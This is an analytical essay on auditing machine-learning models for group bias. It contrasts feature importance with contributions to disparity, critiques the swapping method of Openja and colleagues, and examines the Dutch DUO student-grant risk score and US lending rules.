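Even with a sound label, there is a good reason for some features to affect the groups differently, such as lifting ability for the moving company's jobs. Dutta and colleagues call such features "critical". They call the disparity that critical features account for "exempt" and the rest "non-exempt".

A simple way to split a gap is to compare people with the same value of the critical feature. Suppose an employer uses a coding test that 60% of men and 40% of women pass. It interviews 80% of those who pass, whatever their sex, but 30% of the men and 20% of the women who fail. Overall, it interviews 60% of men and 44% of women, a gap of 16 percentage points:

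- **Exempt part:** passing raises the chance of an interview from an average of 25% to 80%. Multiplying that 55-point rise by the 20-point difference in pass rates gives 11 points.
- **Non-exempt part:** among people who fail, men have a 10-point advantage. On average, half of each sex fails, so this adds 5 points.

The split can falsely indicate bias when the critical feature is itself biased. Suppose the coding test gives 1 point for high ability and an extra point to every man. The employer ignores the test, reviews each applicant's code and hires everyone with high ability, which is half of each sex. The applicants who scored 1 on the test are women with high ability and men with low ability. The employer hires all of these women and none of these men, so the split shows a disparity against men, although sex affects nobody's chances.

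Dutta and colleagues list six properties that a measure of non-exempt disparity should have, and prove that no measure calculated from the recorded data alone can have all six. Their proof uses two situations with identical records. Suppose a model selects men who pass a test and women who fail it, and half of each sex passes. If the test is accurate for everyone, the model rejects every capable woman. If it is accurate for men but reversed for women, the model selects exactly the capable people of both sexes. An auditor who sees only sex, test results and decisions cannot tell which situation is real.

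Their own measure has all six properties, but to use it, an auditor needs to know the causal process that generated the data. Measures that don't require this knowledge either miss disparities that cancel out overall or sometimes raise false alarms. In one simulation with unbiased labels, training a model to remove a falsely detected disparity made the model much less accurate and slightly increased its actual non-exempt disparity.

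### Permitted and forbidden paths

Causal accounts of fairness start with a diagram of what affects what, and then classify each route from the protected attribute to the decision as acceptable or not. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) discusses a well-known study of Berkeley admissions. The university admitted a smaller share of women than of men, but women had applied to more competitive departments. After adjusting for department, women had a slightly higher admission rate.

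This clears the university only if department choice is what Kilbertus and colleagues call a resolving variable, one that the protected attribute affects in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. Someone who thinks schools steer girls away from certain subjects may not accept department choice as one. Kilbertus and colleagues also use "proxy" more narrowly than usual, for a feature that correlates with the protected attribute and should not affect the prediction.

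They describe two attitudes to features that are neither resolving variables nor proxies. A sceptic objects to every path from the protected attribute to the decision unless a resolving variable blocks it. A benevolent observer accepts every path unless it passes through a proxy. Take the lender whose five features produced a 17-point gap in mean scores. Suppose its experts call income resolving and postcode a proxy, but have no view on the length of the credit file. Suppose also that group membership affects each feature separately. The benevolent observer objects only to the 9.6 points from postcode. The sceptic also objects to the 6.0 points from credit files, for a total of 15.6.

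Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, divide the statistical parity gap among three kinds of path:

- **Direct:** the model uses the protected attribute itself.
- **Indirect:** the attribute affects something the model uses, such as education.
- **Spurious:** the attribute correlates with something the model uses but does not cause it.

Someone then decides which paths business necessity permits. If it permits none, the model must satisfy statistical parity. If it permits them all, the model should satisfy predictive parity, which means that people with the same prediction have the same average outcome in both groups. No model can satisfy both unless the label is unrelated to group membership. Plečko and Bareinboim present the two criteria as ends of a spectrum, which helps show what people disagree about but does not settle it, because someone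 still has to choose the paths. Even sorting features into paths can be contentious. Their standard diagram places postcode among the variables that the protected attribute does not affect, which is doubtful in a country with a history of redlining.

They also say that a permitted path's effect on the prediction should equal its effect on the real outcome. If income differences lower group B's repayment rate by 5 percentage points but lower its predicted rate by 8, business necessity justifies only 5 of those 8 points.

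*Mind the Gap* (2024) extends this limit to decisions, where a cutoff can turn a small difference into a large one. Suppose that, because of income, every applicant in group A has a 55% chance of repaying and every applicant in group B has a 45% chance. A lender with a cutoff of 50% approves all of group A and nobody in group B. Income may justify only 10 points of this 100-point gap in approvals under "weak" business necessity, but all of it under "strong" business necessity.

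Both limits depend on the label. The health model's predictions of cost were about equally accurate for Black and White patients, so it came close to predictive parity for cost. An auditor who took cost as the real outcome and permitted every path would have found little wrong with the model.

A path from group to decision can also look permitted when it shouldn't be. The college that admits only group A does so by subtracting the score on a fair test from the score on a test that gives group A an extra point. If the biased test is critical, every such path runs through a permitted feature. Dutta and colleagues still count the disparity as non-exempt, because the biased test alone could not have produced it.

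The diagram also needs support from outside the data. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that, even when everyone agrees on the resolving variables, the recorded data cannot in general show whether a model discriminates in the sceptic's sense. Experiments can test some of the arrows. Kusner and Loftus suggest showing health workers two patient profiles that differ only in a name associated with an ethnic group. They warn that such experiments can understate discrimination, because few aspects of ethnicity are as easy to change as a name.

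### Who decides what is justified

Most of these researchers leave the choice of acceptable features to people outside statistics. Plečko and Bareinboim expect social consensus and the law to settle it. Dutta and colleagues want lawyers and social scientists involved, and quote the view that "we still need a human person applying human judgements". There is a good argument for this. A lifting test and a biased aptitude test can both predict the label and favour men, so telling them apart takes someone who knows what the job requires. A rule with no exemptions also has a drawback. When Dutta and colleagues trained a model to equalise outcomes between groups, it gave much less weight to the critical feature.

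A biased input can be wrongly accepted as a business need. Hertweck and Heitz give the example of a bank whose clerks are more lenient with men than with women who miss a repayment deadline. A woman is then more likely to repay than a man with the same credit history. If the bank treats credit history as a legitimate feature and approves men and women with the same history at the same rate, it disadvantages women.

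Dutta and colleagues' measure does not protect against this. Adding a feature to the critical list never increases the non-exempt disparity, and if every feature is on the list, the disparity is zero. A firm that writes its own list can therefore make any model pass. Outside review can help. In *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the US Supreme Court rejected an employer's aptitude tests because they were not related to the job.

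Expertise alone is not enough either. Using cost as the label for the health model was standard practice. Obermeyer and colleagues note that the Society of Actuaries judged the ten most widely used models by how well they predicted cost, and that non-profit hospitals, academics and government agencies built similar models. But finding a better label also took detailed medical knowledge. Kusner and Loftus recommend involving the people a model affects, who may know of problems its designers missed.

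Experts therefore have to decide whether a contribution counts as bias, but they should require better evidence than a feature's ability to predict the label. An auditor can check whether people with the same feature value have the same outcomes across groups, preferably using an outcome that the firm's staff did not influence. At the bank with lenient clerks, this check would show women repaying more often than men with the same credit history.

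Where experts still disagree, the auditor can report how each judgement changes the number of points that unjustified features add to the gap. For the lender with the 17-point gap, these features add 9.6 points if the experts reject only postcode, and 20.6 if they also reject credit files and income.

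## What happens when real data sets are ranked both ways

An invented lender can show that a feature's importance may differ from its contribution to a group gap, but not how often this happens in practice. Several researchers have ranked the features of real data sets for both accuracy and bias. Their results conflict, largely because they measured different things and called them all bias.

### Swapping one feature or two

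Openja and colleagues wanted a method that would find bias-inducing features without anyone naming the protected attributes in advance. They trained models on four public data sets, then altered the test records and measured how far the predictions moved. Their basic procedure, single swapping, has three steps:

1. Divide the feature's values into two categories, such as male and female, or the lower and upper halves of a numerical range.
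2. Pick a share of the test records at random and give each one a random value from the opposite category. Leave everything else alone.
3. Run the model on the altered records and measure the distance between the new distribution of predictions and the original one.

They repeated this for 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of the records and with four measures of distance, including the Wasserstein distance. The larger the distance, the more "bias-inducing" they consider the feature.

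Single swapping misses indirect effects. If sex affects people's jobs and the model uses job, changing the sex column alone leaves out the part of the effect that runs through job. Openja and colleagues therefore added double swapping, which needs an assumed causal order of the features. The analyst can place some features by hand, usually putting race or sex first, and a statistical rule places the rest. Each earlier feature is then paired with a later one, and the pair's score has two parts:

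- **Direct part:** make two copies of the data with the later feature swapped, swap the earlier feature in only one of them, and measure the distance between the two sets of predictions.
- **Indirect part:** make two copies with the earlier feature swapped, swap the later feature in only one of them, and measure the distance again.

A feature's total is the sum of its scores with all the later features.

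Openja and colleagues compared these totals with average absolute SHAP values and labelled some features by their position in the two rankings. They then tested the effect of removing these features:

| Data set | Prediction | High on both | High bias score, low importance | Low bias score, high importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese students | Final grade | Mother's education, health | Sex, activities | Absences |
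| Cleveland heart patients | Heart disease | Number of major vessels, heart-scan result | Age, resting electrocardiogram | Exercise electrocardiogram |
| COMPAS defendants | Reoffending | Age | None | None |
| Portuguese bank clients | Taking out a term deposit | Length of last phone call | Personal loan, credit default | Housing loan |

They concluded that single swapping ranks features much as SHAP does, while double swapping measures something different. They therefore recommend that developers treat bias and importance as separate properties, and they see features with a high bias score and low importance as good candidates for removal.

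### A missing factor of six

To measure how well two rankings agree, Openja and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation. For m features, where d is the difference between a feature's two ranks, the formula is:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × Σd² / [m(m² − 1)]

Spearman's rank correlation equals 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The accepted manuscript leaves out the factor of 6 in the formula. Without it, unrelated rankings score about 0.83 and opposite ones 0.67, so almost any two rankings seem to agree.

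The bank data show how much this matters. The squared differences between the SHAP ranks and the double-swapping ranks add up to 118, and m(m² − 1) is 720 for nine features. The printed formula gives 1 − 118/720, or 0.84. The correct one gives 1 − 708/720, or 0.02. The same correction applies to the other reported values, here for the Hellinger distance, another of the four measures:

| Data set | SHAP and single swapping: reported | Corrected | SHAP and double swapping: reported | Corrected |
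|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.17 |
| Heart patients | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| COMPAS | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Bank clients | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.02 |

The double-swapping figures for the heart data set are the least certain, because the published ranks put two features in second place and do not reproduce the reported 0.88.

The correction undermines the claim that single swapping can stand in for SHAP. That claim now holds well only for the heart patients. On three of the four data sets, double swapping also agrees with SHAP much less than Openja and colleagues thought. This seems to strengthen their case for distinguishing bias from importance, although a ranking can disagree with SHAP without measuring bias.

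### The assumed order decides much of the ranking

Double swapping adds up a feature's pair scores over all the later features, so a feature near the start of the order has more scores in its total. The indirect part makes this worse because it measures the effect of changing the later feature and credits it to the earlier one, whether or not the earlier feature affects the later one.

Suppose a model ignores feature 1 and uses features 2 and 3. Swapping feature 2 moves the predictions by a distance of 0.3 and swapping feature 3 moves them by 0.1, whatever else has been swapped. With the order 1, 2, 3, the totals are:

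| Feature | Single swapping | Double swapping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ignored by the model) | 0 | 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0 |

The ignored feature ties for first place, and a feature that the model does use scores zero because nothing comes after it.

The student data closely fit this pattern. Openja and colleagues list double-swapping ranks for 17 of the 23 features, and among those 17 the rank correlation between the Hellinger ranking and the assumed order is 0.96. The last eight features in the order are also the bottom eight in the ranking. Absences come last in the order and rank 22nd, although they rank second by SHAP and in the top three by single swapping. Their "less biased" label probably reflects little more than their position in the order.

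The rank of sex has the same explanation. Sex comes first in the order and ranks second by double swapping, but it ranks 21st by SHAP and near the bottom by single swapping. The paper reports scores for six later features paired with both sex and health. Health scores higher in all six pairs, yet sex outranks it because sex accumulates scores from four more later features.

For COMPAS and the bank clients, the published ranks do not match the pair scores from which they should follow. Adding up the COMPAS scores gives:

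- **Age:** 4.85
- **Race:** 4.19
- **Sex:** 4.00
- **Prior offences:** 0.87
- **Severity of the charge:** 0, because it is last in the order

The published ranking instead puts prior offences second, the charge third, race fourth and sex fifth. If the inputs are ranked by their sums, the correlation with SHAP drops from 0.90 to 0.10. This is the only data set on which double swapping seemed to agree with SHAP, and that agreement may be due to a mistake.

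In the bank data, the sums put the housing loan first and the length of the phone call last, but the published ranking puts the personal loan first and the phone call second. The paper gives two different causal orders for these data, which may explain the mismatch. The heart data also fit the pattern less well, because the number of major vessels is eleventh of 12 in the causal order but ranks near the top. The assumed order is therefore a serious problem for the method, but it cannot explain every published rank.

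### A bias score without groups

A deeper problem with both kinds of swapping is that they never compare one group with another. They compare everyone's predictions before the swap with everyone's predictions after it, so they measure how much a model relies on a feature, which is a form of importance.

For yes-or-no decisions, the total variation distance, one of the four measures, is the change in the overall approval rate. This change can be very different from the gap between groups.

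- **A large gap with a score of zero:** a lender approves every man and no woman, and half the applicants are men. After an auditor swaps the recorded sex of a random half of the applicants, the model rejects the swapped men and approves the swapped women. It still approves 50% overall, so the score is zero, although the group gap is 100 percentage points.
- **A large score with no gap:** a lender rejects anyone with a missed payment, which is 10% of men and 10% of women. After the auditor swaps this feature for half the applicants, the approval rate falls from 90% to 50%. The score is 0.4, although the lender approves men and women at the same rate.

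The score also depends on how common each category is. If 80% of the applicants in the first case were men, swapping would lower the approval rate from 80% to 50%, for a score of 0.3, but the gap would still be 100 points. Rare traits tend to get high scores for this reason. That may help explain why credit default, presumably a rare trait among bank clients, ranks third by double swapping and last by SHAP.

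Swapping can reveal discrimination if the analyst keeps track of whose predictions change. Openja and colleagues cite the lawsuit over admissions at Harvard. A report by the plaintiff's expert, the economist Peter Arcidiacono, described a male Asian-American applicant with a 25% chance of admission. Changing only his race raised the chance to 36% if he was white, 77% if he was Hispanic and 95% if he was African-American. Unlike a distance between two overall distributions, that comparison shows which groups differ and in which direction.

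Openja and colleagues say that domain experts should decide whether the bias from a feature is acceptable. But their scores would give those experts a list of influential features without showing which group each one favours.

### What happened when they removed features

The removal tests are more informative because they compared groups. Openja and colleagues retrained each model without one of the labelled features and checked several fairness measures, including the statistical parity gap. They had not chosen a protected attribute, so they used each remaining feature in turn to define the groups. For example, they checked the student model for gaps by study time and family support as well as by age and sex.

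They counted a result as a win or a loss only if it was statistically significant and not negligible in size. Adding up their counts by label gives:

| Label | Features removed | Fairness comparisons | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High bias score, low importance | 6 | 82 | 0 | 12 |
| Low bias score, high importance | 3 | 41 | 0 | 7 |
| High on both | 6 | 78 | 0 | 37 |

Removing a feature never significantly improved fairness. Dropping the supposed candidates for removal reduced fairness in 15% of comparisons, and dropping features with low bias scores did so in 17%, so the bias score helped little in choosing which features to remove. The comparisons overlap heavily because they reuse the same few models, so the small difference between the two rates is not meaningful.

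Removing features that ranked high on both lists did the most damage, with losses in 47% of comparisons. Deleting influential features in the hope of making a model fairer is therefore risky. This fits the earlier example in which removing payment history widened the approval gap.

Openja and colleagues nevertheless report that removing features such as students' activities can improve fairness. They acknowledge that the improvements are not significant, and rely partly on a combined score:

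combined score = accuracy + precision + recall + F1 − five fairness measures

Recall is the share of actual positives that the model labels positive, precision is the share of its positive predictions that are correct, and F1 combines the two. All four performance measures are percentages, so they can add up to 400, while the fairness measures are mostly fractions below 1. In the student data, with groups defined by age, the original model scores 233.12 − 1.70, or 231.42. Without the activities feature, the score is 237.58 − 1.71, or 235.87. The improvement comes entirely from predictive performance, and the fairness penalty is slightly larger.

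One of the five fairness measures, the disparate impact ratio, also has the wrong sign in the combined score when it is below 1. The ratio divides one group's rate of favourable decisions by the other's, so the fair value is 1. The combined score subtracts the ratio, so any fall raises the score, even a fall from 1 towards 0, which is a move away from fairness. When Openja and colleagues removed the length of the phone call from the bank model, the ratio between groups with different account balances dropped from 0.129 to 0, which counts as an improvement in the combined score.

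The COMPAS results show what can go wrong. For groups defined by race, the model without age has the highest combined score of the options tested:

| Measure | All five features | Without age |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.4% | 57.5% |
| Recall | 69.6% | 77.1% |
| Statistical parity gap | 26 points | 42 points |
| Difference in false positive rates | 28 points | 48 points |
| Combined score | 256.59 | 257.45 |

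Removing age made the racial gaps much larger and the model less accurate. Age ranks first only because removing it led the model to predict reoffending for more people, which raised recall. The paper says that the fairness measures improve for racial groups, but its figures show that they get worse.

Openja and colleagues also combined feature removal with three existing techniques for reducing bias in training data. One, FairSMOTE, balances the data by generating artificial records for smaller subgroups. On the student data, it produced significant improvements in 58 of 207 comparisons when the model kept all its features, and in 67 of 198 after they removed mother's education. They infer that removing an important, biased feature helps when a developer also uses such a technique.

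The extra wins came from recall and F1. On the four measures that compare groups, FairSMOTE won 38 of 92 comparisons with all the features and 32 of 88 without mother's education. Each count also compares a model with the same model before FairSMOTE, so if removing a feature makes the starting model worse, there is more room for improvement.

Openja and colleagues are right that importance and bias are different, but their experiments don't show it. Both of their rankings measure influence, and they differ largely because of the assumed order. Testing whether importance and bias differ requires a bias score that uses people's group membership.

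### Rankings that use the groups

The removal and shuffling scores from Little and colleagues are bias scores of this kind. In their simulation, where the right answer is known, the scores identified the two features linked to group membership.

Little and colleagues also calculated matching scores for accuracy, which were positive for all five features that affected the label. An auditor with only the accuracy scores could not have distinguished the two features linked to the group from the other three. The result held for yes-or-no and numerical labels, although the scores for yes-or-no labels were noisier.

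However, the simulation tests only half of the distinction. None of its unimportant features was linked to the group, so it could not produce a feature that matters little for accuracy but a lot for the gap.

Little and colleagues then applied the removal score to two real data sets, with gender as the protected attribute in both:

| | Adult (US census) | German Credit |
|---|---|---|
| People | 45,222 | 1,000 |
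| Prediction | Income above $50,000 | Good or bad credit risk |
| Columns after splitting up categories | 96 | 56 |
| Accuracy | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Fairness score (higher is fairer) | 0.85 | 0.94 |

In the Adult data, the column for being a husband, a very direct proxy for sex, had the worst fairness score of all. Capital gains was one of the most useful features for accuracy. Weekly hours worked helped accuracy but harmed fairness. Using Shapley values and the equal opportunity gap, Amri-Jouidel and colleagues also found that hours widened the gap between men and women in census data. Agreement between such different methods is good evidence that the finding about hours does not depend on a single measure.

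In the German Credit data, loan length and loan amount were both useful for accuracy and fair. A ranking by importance would therefore have put fair features near the top in this data set, but a feature that harms fairness near the top in the other. Little and colleagues take this as a sign that choosing better features may sometimes improve both fairness and accuracy.

The rankings from real data are less certain than the simulated ones. Little and colleagues used their shortcut of training many small models, here 2,000, each on a random 20% of the people and 20% of the columns. In the Adult data, each model used about 19 of the 96 columns, so when the husband column was missing, most of its possible substitutes were usually missing too. This partly prevents other features from taking over for a removed one, but the score then describes an average small model, not the full model a lender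 or employer would use. The paper reports no significance tests for the real data. Its main check is that the results agree with other studies of the same two data sets.

### When one score seems to find both

By contrast, Pelegrina, Couceiro and Duarte argue in *A preprocessing Shapley value-based approach to detect relevant and disparity prone features* that a single number can identify both the features that make a model accurate and those that lead to unequal results.

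They compute their number without a trained model. They start with a statistical measure of how strongly a set of features depends on the label, from 0 for no relation to 1 for the strongest, and use the Shapley formula to divide the total dependence among the features. They compared each feature's share with its contribution to the accuracy of a neural network, and found rank correlations of 0.93 for COMPAS and 0.91 for Adult. For two data sets that aren't about people, on rice grains and red wine, the correlations were about 1 and 0.91.

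Next they compared the same shares with a measure of disparity. The rank correlation was about 1 for three features in COMPAS (age, race and sex) and 0.94 for six features in Adult (age, race, gender, marital status, family relationship and native country). Three features would fall into the same order by chance one time in six, so the COMPAS result is weak evidence. The Adult result would happen by chance less than one time in a hundred, so it needs another explanation.

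This happens because Pelegrina and colleagues compare each feature with a different gap, the one between its own categories. They compare age's share with the gap between age groups, race's share with the gap between racial groups, and so on. An auditor, by contrast, usually has a fixed pair of groups, such as men and women, and wants to know how much each feature adds to the gap between them. Pelegrina and colleagues also leave capital gains and hours worked out of the disparity comparison, because they do not treat those features as sensitive.

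The two rankings are more likely to agree when a feature's contribution to bias is measured by the gap between the groups that the feature itself defines. The disparity measure here is the difference in accuracy between those groups. Suppose that 90% of younger defendants and 50% of older ones reoffend, and that a model knows only which category a person is in. It does best by predicting that younger defendants will reoffend, which is right 90% of the time. For older defendants it is right 50% of the time whatever it predicts, so the accuracy gap is 40 points. If 70% of both categories reoffended, age would be unrelated to the label and the accuracy gap would be zero. A feature that is strongly related to the label will therefore often split people into groups for which the model is not equally accurate.

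The link is not guaranteed even then. If 80% of younger defendants and 20% of older ones reoffend, the model predicts that all the younger defendants will reoffend and none of the older ones will. It is right 80% of the time in both groups, so the accuracy gap is zero even though age is strongly associated with reoffending. The statistical parity gap is 100 points.

Using an accuracy gap also limits one of their conclusions about COMPAS. They found a low share and a small accuracy gap for sex, and say that sex does not lead to disparate results. But Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women reoffended less often than men with the same COMPAS score, so a small accuracy gap in one model does not rule out other disparities by sex.

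Another part of the same study is closer to what an auditor needs. Pelegrina and colleagues calculated whether pairs of features carry overlapping information about the label. For COMPAS, the dependence on the label was:

| Features | Sum of separate values | Value together |
|---|---|---|
| Prior offences and age | 0.246 | 0.298 |
| Prior offences and race | 0.252 | 0.208 |

Prior offences and age are more predictive together than separately, since the same record can mean something different for a 20-year-old and a 50-year-old. Prior offences are also correlated with race. African-American defendants in the data had 4.24 on average, compared with 2.29 for white defendants. The most important feature in this ranking is therefore also a likely source of the racial gap. That gap grew when Openja and colleagues removed age, possibly because the model then relied more on prior offences. Neither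 study measured how much prior offences contributed to the gap, which would have settled the question.

For Adult, family relationship and capital gains had the largest shares in a score based only on the label. Little and colleagues singled out the same two features, the husband column because it harmed fairness and capital gains because it helped accuracy. The evidence therefore favours keeping separate rankings for accuracy and fairness when the pair of groups is fixed. Dependence on the label is a reasonable early guide to which features will matter for accuracy, and perhaps to which ways of dividing people into groups deserve a closer look.

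### How often accuracy and fairness conflict

The broadest comparison, *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Measuring and Explaining Metric Compatibility*, is a 2026 conference paper covering six data sets, seven models and six methods for reducing bias. Zhang, Yang and colleagues examined whether measures of fairness and usefulness move in the same direction, rather than ranking features.

They describe each measure by a list of contributions from the attributes and their combinations. They compare two lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the contributions are in the same proportions, 0 if the lists are unrelated and −1 if the proportions are the same but the signs are opposite. The median similarity between the fairness and usefulness lists was about 0.

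On these data sets, an auditor could typically infer little about a feature's effect on fairness from its effect on accuracy. The median would be well below zero if the features that make models accurate usually made them unfair, and well above zero if those features usually made them fair.

Accuracy and fairness can conflict even when the similarity is zero. Suppose one feature adds 3 units to accuracy and takes 4 from fairness, while another adds 4 to accuracy and 3 to fairness. The similarity is zero because the products 3 × −4 and 4 × 3 cancel, but the first feature still involves a trade-off, much like hours worked in the Adult data. The second involves none. A median can also hide individual cases of strong conflict or strong agreement.

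Zhang and colleagues found that the conflicts came from a small number of interactions, each among only a few attributes. Methods for reducing bias weakened the links between fairness and usefulness in general, including the helpful ones, without removing these conflicts. A developer who uses such a method may therefore lose some of the cases in which a change would have improved both.

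## What goes wrong when an auditor reads importance as bias

An auditor who treats a feature's importance as its contribution to bias may clear a biased model, blame a feature that contributes little to the bias, or overlook one that contributes a lot. A Dutch system for checking student grants can illustrate all three errors because its scoring rules and its effects on different groups are public.

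### The Dutch student-grant checks

Dutch students who live away from their parents can receive a larger grant. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch Executive Agency for Education (DUO) used a risk score to help choose which of these students to check, mostly through home visits. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, give the full rules, which did not involve machine learning:

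score = education factor × (points for distance and age + a correction for some students)

The education factor ran from 0.8 for university students to 1.2 for students at the lowest vocational level. Students got more points for being younger and for living closer to their parents. A score of 60 or more meant high risk. DUO staff then went through the students in order of score and chose whom to check.

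Migration background was not a feature. But in 2023 members of the Tweede Kamer (2023), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, asked about a finding by journalists that 97% of a sample of court cases over alleged misuse of the grant involved students with a migration background. The national statistics office later supplied totals by background, which Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) analyses. A non-European background means that the student or at least one parent was born outside Europe. For 2014, the figures were:

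| Students | Share with a non-European background |
|---|---|
| All 248,650 grant recipients | 22.0% |
| Students with a high-risk score | 36.0% |
| Students selected for a check | 63.2% |

Students with a non-European background were 2.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a high-risk score, and 6.2 times as likely to be selected for a check. Based on the totals, about 28% of the first group and 14% of the second had high-risk scores, a statistical parity gap of about 14 percentage points.

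DUO's visits found misuse by about 60% of the selected students with a non-European background, compared with 17% of the other selected students. Staff had not selected students at random, so these rates partly reflect how they chose. Algorithm Audit concluded that nobody could tell from the data whether misuse was more common in one group, because DUO's random sample was too small. Students with a non-European background were also 3.0 times as likely as other students to get a visit that found nothing wrong.

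DataGuidance's *Netherlands* reports that in November 2024 the Dutch data protection authority found that DUO had violated EU data protection law. According to Computable, the authority saw no objective justification for the criteria and concluded that the system had indirectly discriminated. Under EU law, a neutral rule indirectly discriminates if it puts a protected group at a disadvantage and is not an appropriate and necessary way to reach a legitimate aim.

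The government had already apologised and announced €61 million in compensation. The Dutch Ministry of Education's *Vervolgstappen controle uitwonendenbeurs* describes a case where a court excluded DUO's evidence because the selection had been discriminatory. For the same reason, the plan described in Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against* also pays students who did misuse the grant.

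### Clearing a model because the protected attribute ranks low

Migration background had an importance of zero in DUO's score. An auditor who took that as proof of fairness would have missed the 14-point gap. NL Times' *Dutch education agency indirectly discriminated against students with diverse background* (2024) reports the responsible minister's explanation that background was not a criterion, but staff selected students by characteristics more common among people with a migration background.

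DUO did not record migration background, but it used other data it recorded to distinguish between students. The chair of the data protection authority said DUO had initially overlooked this kind of discrimination, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024).

A protected attribute's low importance rank is weak evidence against bias, even when the model includes that attribute. Developers can make a protected attribute's importance score understate its role, so Begley and colleagues advise against using these scores to measure unfairness.

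A model can rely on a protected attribute without producing a gap between groups. Begley and colleagues trained a correction to their census model to equalise its predictions for men and women. In the corrected model, marital status still widened the gap, but sex and family relationship narrowed it by almost the same amount. An auditor who had the sex input removed would probably have brought back much of the gap. Using sex as an input might still be illegal, but that is a separate question from whether it widens the gap.

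### Blaming the feature at the top

The features that move a score most are not always the ones that widen the gap. Take a 21-year-old student in higher professional education who lives 3 km from their parents. DUO's rules give this student a score of 65. Changing one feature at a time gives these ranges:

| Feature changed | Lowest score | Highest score | Effect on the gap in 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
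| Distance to parents | 15 | 105 | Widened it |
| Age | 45 | 85 | Narrowed it |
| Type of education | 52 | 78 | Widened it |

These ranges are only a rough guide to importance, because they don't account for how many students are in each category. Still, an auditor who blamed the top two features for widening the gap would have been right about the first, distance, but wrong about the second.

Age narrowed the gap because the rules gave older students fewer points, and students with a non-European background, who made up 43.2% of recipients aged 25 to 50, were older on average. If DUO had responded to an audit by giving everyone the points for ages 21 and 22, a 30-year-old who otherwise matched the student above would have gone from 45 points to 65 and become high risk. An 18-year-old in the same type of education who lived 7 km from their parents would have dropped from 75 to 55 and stopped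 being high risk. The change would probably have widened the gap, much as removing age from the COMPAS model widened the gap between racial groups.

Sometimes the most important feature does deserve attention. In the original census model from Begley and colleagues, marital status contributed more to accuracy than any other feature and was also a major contributor to the gap between men and women.

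### Missing a feature further down

Type of education had the smallest effect on DUO's score, but it was a strong proxy for non-European background. Students with that background made up 63.3% of recipients at the lowest vocational level and 13.2% of those at university. Their share varied less with distance from their parents, from 42.1% of students living within a kilometre (but not in the same postcode) to 11.1% of those living more than 50 km away.

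A small adjustment can also move a student across a cutoff. A 23-year-old who lived 3 km from their parents scored 66 at the lowest vocational level and 44 at university. Before any correction, 23 of the rules' 40 combinations of age and known distance were high risk at the lowest vocational level, compared with 15 at university.

In an answer to the Tweede Kamer (2024), the government said that the statistical link between type of education and misuse was too weak to justify using the feature. An auditor who started at the top of an importance chart and stopped early would have missed this feature, even though it widened the gap and did little to identify misuse.

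A single figure for each feature can also hide differences between types of education. At the lowest vocational level, distance from parents was hardly a proxy for a non-European background. Students with that background made up 57.5% of those who lived within a kilometre of their parents and 53.5% of those who lived furthest away. For the other types of education, the share fell as distance increased.

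Missing values can hide a proxy too. DUO gave students a score of zero if it did not know where their parents lived, which was common for refugees and other migrants. In 2019, these zeros offset the effect of the known distances, which could make the score seem to have become fair. Among students with a known distance, the totals imply that about 48% of those with a non-European background had high-risk scores, compared with 34% of everyone else. With the zeros included, students with a non-European background were only 0.9 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to have a high-risk score.

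Many small proxies are even easier to miss. In the lender example, 30 minor features about spending raised the gap in mean scores from 17 points to 32. DUO's staff also chose whom to check using several smaller criteria that were not part of the score. They considered floor area per resident and whether a student was registered with relatives, and their instructions excluded student houses from home visits.

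This manual step added more to the disparity than the score did. Among students with high-risk scores, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be selected as those of Dutch origin. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual employees were prejudiced, but did not study which criteria caused the difference. An importance chart for the score would have left out this step. An auditor therefore has to compare the groups' final outcomes as well as their scores.

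### Treating the reasons for a refusal as evidence about groups

US lenders must be able to tell a refused applicant the principal reasons for the decision. According to the official commentary on the federal lending regulation, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. One method it accepts for choosing them is to find the features on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants. For a weighted sum, these are the features with the most negative SHAP values.

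The reasons can be accurate and still leave out the feature that separates two groups. Suppose a lender starts everyone at 710 points and approves applicants who end up with at least 600. Two applicants have the same record:

- **Missed payments:** −40
- **High debts:** −30
- **Recent applications for credit:** −20
- **Short credit file:** −15

The first applicant scores 605 and gets the loan. The second also loses 10 points for having moved house recently, scores 595 and is refused. If most of group B has moved recently and few people in group A have, this deduction will lower group B's approval rate. But the move won't appear in a letter that lists the four largest deductions, although it is the only difference between the two applicants.

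Collecting all the letters would not solve the problem, because the lender sends them only to people it refused. Missed payments could be the most common reason for refusal in both groups even if the lender refused one group at twice the rate of the other. Similarly, a student could learn that living close to their parents had raised their DUO score without learning how often the score affected other students like them.

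Disparate-impact analysis starts from group outcomes instead. As The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *When Machines Discriminate* (2026) summarises the doctrine, a neutral system that harms a protected group is unlawful unless it serves a substantial and important interest and there is no less discriminatory way to design it. The two duties therefore require different evidence:

| | Reasons for a refusal | Disparate-impact analysis |
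|---|---|---|
| People covered | One refused applicant | All applicants |
| Comparison | The applicant and a benchmark, such as the average applicant | One group and another |
| Data on group membership | Not needed | Recorded or estimated |
| Next step | The applicant can correct an error or improve their record | The lender has to justify the practice and consider alternatives |

The duty to give reasons remains in force, but federal enforcement of disparate-impact rules has weakened. In April 2025, the president issued an executive order telling federal agencies to give such enforcement low priority, and a year later the CFPB removed its effects test. As of late 2026, the CFPB's reading of the lending statute still conflicts with the courts' reading.

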